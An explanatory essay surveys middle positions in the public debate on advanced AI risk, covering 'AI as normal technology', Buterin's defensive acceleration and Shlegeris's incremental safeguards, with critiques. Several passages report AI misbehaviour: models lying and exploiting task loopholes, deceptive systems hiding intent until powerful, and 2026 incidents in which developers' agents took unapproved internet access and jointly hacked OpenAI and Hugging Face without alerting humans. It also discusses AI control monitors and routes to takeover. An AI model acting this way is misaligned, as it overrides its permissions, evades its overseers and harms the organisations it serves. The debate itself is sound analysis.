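# Intermediate positions in the public debate on advanced AI risk, and whether they can organise

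## What lies between the two poles?

The public debate on advanced AI risk concerns how likely increasingly capable AI systems are to do catastrophic harm, and what governments and companies should do about it. Press accounts usually describe two camps. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) described opinion in Silicon Valley as running between "two poles", one held by people who want AI to advance as quickly as possible. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* applied the same division to the boardroom fight in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many researchers, officials and citizens belong to neither camp. Whether they could act together depends partly on what they have in common, and "in between" means several different things.

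*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so GPT-3 was frontier AI in 2020 but no longer is. *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers use a stricter definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, concedes that the word has no precise definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that it refers to anything coherent, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday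 sense, and that his own argument needs only that sense.

A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but people who quote one often have different events in mind. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to surpass humans at all tasks. Scher and colleagues cite these figures together as signs of shared concern, which is reasonable, but averaging them would not make sense. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports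 that critics from across the field call p(doom) subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

### The poles

The pessimistic pole is the view that building superintelligence soon would probably end in human extinction or permanent loss of control, so the world must halt the attempt. Opponents call people who hold this view "doomers". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

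Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, begin their case with how developers make these systems. An automated training process, rather than an engineer writing code line by line, determines a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or more numerical weights. Nobody can reliably read a goal from those weights or write one into them. Developers already struggle to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. If a system far more capable than its developers failed in the same way, they might have no chance to correct it.

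On this view, governments need a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares insist on monitoring and enforcement, because some governments might not accept the danger. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervises those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The training limit is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took roughly four times as much computation. The halt could last decades, though people could go on using existing AI.

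The accelerationist pole is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible with almost no AI-specific limits. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen ranked AI with electricity or above it and called its development and spread "a moral obligation". He argued that large companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", provided that government does not shelter them from competition, and he named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, Andreessen (2023) went further, claiming that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented and calling such deaths "a form of murder" (quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*).

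One strand, effective accelerationism (e/acc), argues from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its pseudonymous co-founder Beff holds that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all express this tendency. He thinks people should speed it up. He argues that regulators work from models too crude for so complex a system, and that they suppress the variety it needs to adapt. He also says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. This makes p(doom) harder to interpret, because a future in which machines replace human beings, which Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe, could be consistent with Beff's aims.

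### Four senses of "between"

The most familiar intermediate position is a numerical one, held by people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20% rather than near certainty or zero. Such an estimate can still lead to a drastic conclusion. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to control superintelligence, but they argue that even someone who accepts only a 10% risk of extinction should support a halt. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against far smaller accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

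A person can also hold a middle position on policy, which means believing that serious AI risk is possible and rejecting both a general halt and unrestricted speed. Scher and colleagues list and reject several proposals of this kind, including government licensing of AI developers, early help for those who defend against AI-enabled attacks, and a joint international development project. "Moderate" is most useful as a name for people who work for such policies, whatever their private estimate of the danger.

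People also differ in how certain they are of their own estimates. Two people can both put the risk at 20%, one because she trusts a detailed model of how things will go, the other because he has no idea and is wary of extreme numbers. They should respond differently to news. The person with no settled model has more reason to seek better evidence and to prefer measures that a government could later reverse.

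Willingness to bargain is a separate matter of tactics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares describes a split between "incrementalists", who think a cautious approach keeps universities, industry and government willing to talk to them, and MIRI, which believes that the public is tired of hedged messages and would respond to a blunt one. Both sides hold their positions sincerely, and both also think their own style is better public relations. A radical aim can also allow for gradual steps. Scher and colleagues include a staged route to their proposed treaty and admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

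People who think catastrophe is more likely don't necessarily favour stricter policies. The value of a safety measure depends on how far it reduces the risk and on its drawbacks, and a high starting risk does not guarantee a large reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, thinks no government will agree to a halt, and works on cheap tests and safeguards that companies might adopt anyway, hoping to lower the chance to 48%. Her colleague starts at 5%, believes a treaty is attainable and would cut the risk to 1%, and campaigns for a halt. Both are reasoning consistently, although the person whose estimate is ten times higher works for the milder policy.

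Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI as a techno-optimist, holds a mixed position. In a debate that Liron Shapira published as *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". He reasons that no single system can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. Yet he has dropped the e/acc label and does not want to push development to full speed. He also gives a 5% chance that silicon substitutes will have replaced every human body by 2050, an outcome that many people would count as doom.

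### Why a single line misleads

Placing everyone on a single line from pessimists to accelerationists, according to how much they fear extinction, misplaces people who doubt that AI is all that powerful. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that true accelerationists are few, and that most people who dismiss doom are sceptical of AI itself, with some expecting a bubble to burst. The line puts these sceptics beside Andreessen, whose central prediction they reject. From the New World's *The AI Trident* argues that the people at the ends of the line, the most committed accelerationists and doomers, "form a horseshoe", because both give AI an almost religious importance.

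In *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Adam David Long divides the debate into three sides rather than two. "Doomers" fear the end of the world, "boosters" fear that regulation will deprive humanity of the benefits of AI, and "realists" worry about what powerful people will do with it. His main example is the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, a Canadian public event on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, another LessWrong post, 67% of the audience agreed with them at the start.

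Their opponents, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, agreed on little beyond the answer "no". LeCun expected AI to do enormous good and treated its dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell questioned whether AI could pose an existential threat in the near term and thought lost jobs and disinformation were more pressing. Long found both of them persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments until he stopped treating them as one side. He thinks Mitchell would have sided with the doomers if the motion had been about whether governments regulate AI too much. The table shows how he expects the camps to answer four questions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks.

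| Question, as of 2023 | Doomers | Realists | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existential risk a major worry now? | Yes | No | No |
| Is over-regulation a bigger danger than under-regulation? | No | No | Yes |
| Is something like AGI likely within five years? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the European Union's draft AI Act a good start? | No, it misses the main risk | Yes | No, it stifles innovation |

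In Long's scheme, each of the three camps stands alone on at least one yes-or-no question, while the other two agree with each other. The camps therefore can't be arranged along a single line. A yes-or-no question would divide such a line at one point, so the middle camp would always share its answer with at least one of the others.

Long's boxes don't fit everyone, however. Readers who commented on his post pointed out that LeCun thinks AGI is a long way off, which undermines the third row. They also asked where to put Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who call AI dangerous but still build it. One commenter proposed separate scales for how large the existential risk is, how worrying concentrated power is, and how hard the risk is to reduce. On those scales, Altman and Yudkowsky largely agree about the danger but disagree about how hard it is to avert. Long accepted much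 of this. When a friend had asked which box he was in himself, he had realised that it depended on the day.

A later and better-known scheme, the "AI triad", also has three camps: accelerationists, safetyists and sceptics. Lam Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, credits the phrase to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Safetyists fear that AI will advance beyond human control. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* defines sceptics as those who distrust stories of both salvation and doomsday and look at how AI deepens existing inequalities.

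The triad makes the middle hard to locate because its safetyist corner contains both a pole and an alternative to it. Tran lists Yudkowsky as a safetyist and gives the camp's programme as licences for frontier models, audits before release and international safety standards, but Yudkowsky's own institute regards such measures as inadequate. Many people in the sceptics' corner reject both a halt and unrestricted speed, but would not think of themselves as halfway to Yudkowsky's position.

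The AI ethics community belongs mostly in this sceptical corner, and among Long's realists. It concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause, and its concerns include biased hiring and facial recognition software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the power of large technology companies. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, is a prominent member. The community has no stable place on the single line, because it shares many accelerationists' belief that a rogue superintelligence is a remote prospect, but also the pessimists' distrust of AI companies and wish for binding rules. Long's realists also include commentators such as Klon Kitchen, whose main fear is China, so even people within this category worry about very different threats.

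Bristow and colleagues examine the supposed split between AI ethics and AI safety, and find a real disagreement beneath the stereotypes. People in AI ethics tend to regard uncontrollable AI agents as a negligible possibility for the foreseeable future, whereas people in AI safety tend to think developers will eventually be able to build them. The two groups also differ in their values. People in AI ethics give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens, while people in AI safety give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations. But both groups want robust regulation and think technology companies neglect their responsibilities. Bristow and colleagues also list disputes that cut across the divide, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology.

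Bristow and colleagues' case against the binary is convincing as a description of the arguments, but weaker as a description of how people hold them. They allow that positions on the separate questions may correlate, but offer no survey to show how strongly. If the correlation were high, a single line between the two poles would be crude but still usable. They also warn that such correlations can grow, because once people sort themselves into opposing groups, there are fewer "surprising validators", their term for those who openly agree with the other side or dissent from their own. Commentators also disagree about who belongs in which group. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide by Katie McQue, separates safetyists from effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. It places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, while Tran places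 him among the safetyists.

None of these maps makes a central position more likely to be true. The centre depends on who is arguing, and a new, more extreme faction would shift it without changing anything about the technology. In their debate, Narayanan and Shapira both appealed to where other people stand. Narayanan claimed that most of humanity does not believe in doom, and Shapira placed a forecast of zero outside the "sane zone". A head count can show that a view is unusual, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that the people counted have examined the question for themselves.

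Cross-party support is also a poor guide to whether a position is moderate. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, joined Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, at a conference in Washington to call for significant restrictions on AI. NPR reported that Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete technological quarantine of China. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a treaty with China and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so his policy position is close to the pessimistic pole.

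## What do the main intermediate positions argue?

Writers who reject both a general halt and unrestricted speed have worked out at least three positions in enough detail to test. These writers start from very different beliefs about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Vitalik Buterin thinks it could arrive in five years or in fifty, and wants the world's defences ready before it arrives. Buck Shlegeris fears that AI companies are on course to destroy the world, but he spends his time persuading them to take precautions that require few resources.

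### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Prakash Narayanan who debated Shapira.) By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They offer their account of AI as the median outcome and decline to give it a probability.

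They separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one. Adoption then spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so the economy can change slowly even when invention is rapid.

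Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in tests it used information that would not exist when a warning was needed.

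In other areas, people and organisations take time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. The outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe.

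They reject superintelligence as a useful concept because they think intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have always increased this power with tools, so the right comparison, on their view, is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them. They expect few tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which an AI talks people into giving a small bonus to charity, because people often give voluntarily. The prediction about persuasion is therefore narrow, and evidence that AI is good at raising donations would not refute it.

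The comparison with AI-assisted people assumes that the AI helping them is on their side, which is what the pessimists doubt. If the most capable systems did not cooperate, people would have to rely on weaker ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers would notice dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible took the order so literally that it ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. A deceptive system might escape notice by behaving well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of it.

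"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. In the paper, this means that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Uncertainty about nuclear war, by contrast, comes mostly from the unpredictability of the future, and more measurement would do little to reduce it.

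#### Resilience over restriction

Governments could respond to dangerous capabilities by limiting who has them, through licences, export controls on chips or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If many services came to depend on a few permitted models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

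They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, so refusing such requests would block honest users and barely inconvenience attackers. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff protect people from fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

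Narayanan and Kapoor hold a middle position on policy, but they do not expect policymakers to succeed by compromising between the camps. Some measures, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and early-warning systems, help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. Others help in one case but do harm in the other. For example, releasing models openly spreads power and equips defenders if AI is normal, but makes a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while preparing to change course. The measures that help in both cases are a more promising basis for cooperation than a compromise on openness, because neither side has to give up its forecast to support them.

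#### The objections, and the evidence of 2026

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, is the broadest criticism. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without first getting its aims right. It also objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative or not immediate. The group, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has also debated Narayanan and Kapoor directly.

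*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes one step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, but effects that are gradual at first could stop being gradual later. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, without specific evidence to the contrary, one should expect familiar patterns to hold. That default is sensible for forecasting office productivity but weaker for loss of control, because earlier technologies such as electricity and the steam engine could not make plans.

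The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of Kapoor and Narayanan's case and rejected the rest. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. But he thought AI's unforeseen abilities made it abnormally dangerous and justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Safety from misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

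Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can win the contest against attackers, and they cite the history of software testing. Fuzzers, programs that feed a system huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have found vulnerabilities at superhuman scale for years. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

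The difficulty is building resilience in time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, and argue that restrictions therefore achieve little. But if they are right, governments also have little time to protect every hospital. They concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work, and that it has taken no concrete federal action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They reply that neglect now will force governments into harsher and less effective restrictions later. That may well be true, and it is a reason to start early, but it does not show that resilience will arrive in time.

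Kapoor and Narayanan have also acknowledged progress in the abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Yet they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This does not contradict their view of the economy, which allows for sudden advances in methods, but it weakens one of the barriers they relied on in 2025, when they stressed how far agents' reliability lagged behind their capabilities.

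Stronger evidence came that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone onto the internet when they were not supposed to and done things nobody had approved. According to NPR, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together without alerting humans to hack OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software.

These incidents undercut one of the essay's reassurances. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to trust a system with important matters only after it had proved itself on lesser ones, but these agents took access that nobody had granted them. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses did not prevent this, because the agents belonged to the developers. Defenders of the normal-technology view can fairly reply that these were hacking attacks, and that the essay had already recommended the remedies: strict limits on what each program can reach, constant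 monitoring and better-protected targets. That is a good answer on policy. But Narayanan and Kapoor defined a speculative risk as one that further observation could clarify, and these agents jointly evaded their developers' controls, which is a relevant observation. A hacked company is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the case for giving misalignment a low priority is weaker than it was in 2025.

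### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, takes superintelligence more seriously. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in the essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential", the last meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He discussed the proposal with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answered his critics and added proposals for regulation.

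He argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defending oneself is easy. In his view, when attacking is easy, either people face a constant risk of catastrophe or someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. He therefore wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority.

This separates him from both poles. He thinks that e/acc, even in a decentralised form, offers no solution to a world where attack is easier than defence, or to the danger that AI will disempower humans altogether. He also thinks that central control fails when the centre is the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He does not favour a general slowdown either,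 because delay forgoes large benefits and, unless the world becomes totalitarian, whoever cheats will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far with nuclear weapons.

#### Two worked cases

His main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media have already stopped two outbreaks. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Within weeks, hospitals everywhere will be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. Meanwhile, most people rely on filtered indoor air, put on a mask when a tester beeps, and stay at home if they test positive.

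These measures don't have to work perfectly, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each case would normally infect three people and that air filtering halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice, and this prevents two thirds of the infections they would have passed on, transmission falls by another 40%, to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. In Buterin's story, about 60% compliance is enough to stop a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid had it struck twenty years earlier. The defences work just as well against a virus designed by a terrorist or an AI system.

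For cybersecurity, Buterin points to secure hardware, sandboxing (which isolates a program from the rest of the machine) and formal verification (which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification). These make an attack harder whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan's history of fuzzers supports his argument, since these powerful software-testing tools spread freely and helped defenders most.

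However, success in cybersecurity is limited evidence that the same approach will work against biological attacks. Companies can restore their systems after a year of damaging attacks, so they can survive a temporary advantage for attackers. Deaths from an engineered disease are irreversible, so defences would have to be in place before the first serious biological attack.

#### Liability and the hardware pause

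The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from the AI safety community. It was that people can build all these defences if powerful AI is fifty years away, but may also need to slow the dangerous work if it is five years away. In 2025 he proposed two measures in response.

The milder one is legal liability, which lets people sue those responsible for harm. Buterin would start with the users of AI, because they decide what to do with it. Liability would make users more cautious, which would push developers towards tools that respond to human direction and away from systems that act for themselves. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give every operator of a data centre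 or laboratory a reason to secure their equipment.

Buterin prefers liability to rules based on a single technical measure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who said it threatened open-source software, but he came to see the threshold as fragile after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Liability also has a serious gap, because courts have little power over militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

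If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Consumer computers would be unaffected. He would want governments to use this power only if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe.

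This proposal is awkward for an advocate of decentralisation because, if each device needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies can stop industrial AI everywhere by withholding its signature. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally than have the United States win a race and impose terms on China. Equal treatment removes one danger of central control, but someone could still capture or threaten a signatory.

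#### If attackers keep the advantage

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He estimates that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so a pause is valuable only if people use it to build lasting defences. He sorts these defences by how an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. He counts Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, among the existing defences against manipulation.

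In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued that an advantage for attackers in one field need not mean failure overall. But it could if the attack were lethal and spread by itself. He was also wary of applying d/acc to weapons, since someone who builds military technology for Ukraine cannot know which war it will be used in a few years later. Buterin himself holds that societies where defence is hard tend to fall into conflict and then into rule by the strongest, so a lasting advantage for attackers would strengthen the case for the central control he wants to avoid. d/acc is best understood as a bet that defenders can gain the advantage before that happens.

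*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that any success d/acc had would last. Buterin relies on people choosing to build only technologies that meet his criteria, and on a culture that rewards them for it. That culture would have to outlive its founders, perhaps until 2200, despite the money and power people could gain by abandoning it. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, but deliberately creating something equally durable is very difficult. Liability partly helps, because it makes safety profitable for people who don't share the philosophy, but it doesn't constrain governments, which can build whatever they think they need.

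Buterin has some evidence that the idea attracts different kinds of people. At a d/acc event in 2024, specialists in biology, computer security, neurotechnology and other fields took an interest in one another's work, which he attributed to their common purpose. But the event was at a conference for Ethereum developers, so most of them probably already shared his outlook.

### Incremental risk reduction

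Shlegeris (2025), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that he spends most of his time looking for measures that AI companies could afford with a low safety budget, and for ways to get them to increase that budget slightly. He contrasts this with the work of "radicals", such as MIRI and the campaign group Pause AI, who seek costly restrictions on the whole industry.

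The premises are about tractability, so people can accept them and still think the danger is high. Shlegeris describes AI companies as full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, yet "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world" through ignorance, greed and ambition. If these companies will build powerful systems anyway and spend little on safety, it matters a great deal how well they spend it. He supports many radical projects, and says he chose his work partly because he has a comparative advantage in technical detail.

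A typical measure comes from AI control, a field that tries to prevent a powerful model from doing serious damage even if it tries to. For example, a company might have a weaker but more trustworthy model check a stronger one's proposed actions and refer suspicious ones to a person. When a reader asked whether persuading companies had achieved anything, someone replied by pointing to the companies now researching AI control, including Google DeepMind, whose safety plan adopts some of it. This is modest evidence of success, since companies can abandon research and plans. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend very similar safeguards, although they consider a hostile AI far less likely.

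#### Does moderate work improve one's reasoning?

Shlegeris spends most of his post on a narrower argument, that working as a moderate improves one's thinking. Moderates mostly address company staff, who know a lot about AI and will notice a bluff. When the staff reject an argument, moderates can find out why and look for a better one. Moderates can also state their doubts without losing this audience, and their requests are specific enough that they can see whether people act on them. Campaigners for radical change have to win the attention of politicians and a public who know little about the subject. Shlegeris thinks this makes many campaigners careless and too attached to slogans.

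He accepts that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies, and he thinks working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement. He also says the benefits he describes are not strong reasons to believe moderates have the right overall strategy.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that moderates come to believe whatever sounds moderate. He cited two reports associated with Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work. One, "bio anchors", compared AI training with biological processes and gave a median estimate of around 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI. The other, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought both now looked absurd and had come from a wish to seem reasonable.

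Yudkowsky accepted other readers' corrections to some of his details. "Bio anchors" appeared in 2020, not 2021, and gave about a 25% chance of arrival by 2040, a less confident forecast than he had implied. Carlsmith's 80% figure was the chance of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, not the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, as Yudkowsky had claimed. Another commenter drew the most useful distinction, between moderate beliefs and moderate strategies. Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was mainly attacking moderate beliefs.

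That distinction only partly answers the criticism, because daily work can affect what people believe. One commenter observed that the better you know people and the more you like them, the harder it is to conclude that their work does harm. The same process helps industries win over their regulators. It could also affect a moderate who knows the facts well but never asks whether the company should exist.

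Another commenter argued that moderates may reason well partly because they have chosen easier questions, such as which safeguard a company can afford, and left aside harder ones, such as how the world should govern AI. The commenter compared Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, and said that almost everything Shlegeris says in favour of moderate work applies even more to physics. A defender replied that people working on either set of questions still need to know how quickly AI will advance and why it might be dangerous, and that skill on these shared questions is what counts. He then withdrew his stronger claim that the two sets of questions barely differ. A related complaint was that technical experts sometimes dismiss a large claim because one detail is unproven, and then go back to smaller questions they can settle.

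Given these replies, Shlegeris's argument is good as it applies to knowledge of companies but weaker as it applies to judgement in general. Contact with informed critics helps people get details right, but they also need critics of their overall strategy, whom they are unlikely to find in their usual audience. A moderate who regularly argued with Yudkowsky might get both kinds of criticism.

The objection to the programme itself is that cheap safeguards may fail against the most capable systems and make companies look safer than they are. Shlegeris concedes that anyone who considers all such measures useless should not spend time advocating them, so his case depends on whether particular safeguards work. The agent incidents of 2026 show why companies need monitoring that stops an attack before it spreads, but also that developers had not reliably prevented such attacks.

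### How the positions compare

| Position | What it expects | What it fears most | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Gradual change over decades, with people in control | Inequality, concentrated power and misuse by people | Resilience, transparency and better evidence, with few limits on access |
| Defensive acceleration | Superintelligence, perhaps within five years | Catastrophe or permanent domination, by AI or by people | Defensive technology and liability, with an emergency limit on computing if needed |
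| Incremental risk reduction | Companies that keep building and spend little on safety | Catastrophe caused by AI companies' systems | Cheap safeguards and slightly larger safety budgets |

The policies are more compatible than the forecasts. A company could adopt Shlegeris's safeguards while a government paid for the defences that Buterin, Kapoor and Narayanan all want. But Kapoor and Narayanan would disagree with Buterin about hardware. They say that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Buterin treats industrial chips as such a bottleneck, at least for a few years.

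### Is there a middle path at all?

Some people who fear extinction reply that these positions are attractive but impossible in practice. A successful middle path would have to keep useful AI available while preventing anyone from building dangerously capable AI until people knew how to do so safely, and they argue that nobody knows how to achieve this. In their view, political systems respond to the overall level of public concern and handle nuance poorly. When concern is low, companies race ahead, and when it is high, governments restrict AI in general, which may burden ordinary products while leaving the most dangerous training runs alone. Even a well-designed rule would have to hold for a long time, as training became cheaper and the temptation to cheat grew.

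If that is right, humanity has only a few real options. It can build AGI quickly and hope that alignment is easy and that people can then manage the resulting world. It can build AGI and accept that machines may replace people. Or it can refuse to build AGI. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction high enough would choose refusal, even if that meant losing AGI's benefits for ever. Moderates' policies could fail because institutions cannot carry them out, even if the moderates are sincere and well informed.

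The best answer starts with the fact that a ban faces the same obstacles. A permanent refusal to build AGI also has to survive cheaper training, rival governments and the temptation to cheat, and for longer. If governments are too clumsy to target only dangerous systems, they may also be too clumsy to enforce a worldwide prohibition. A ban's one real advantage is that a simple line is easier to explain and police than a complicated one. A ban might be the better policy for that reason without being the only feasible one.

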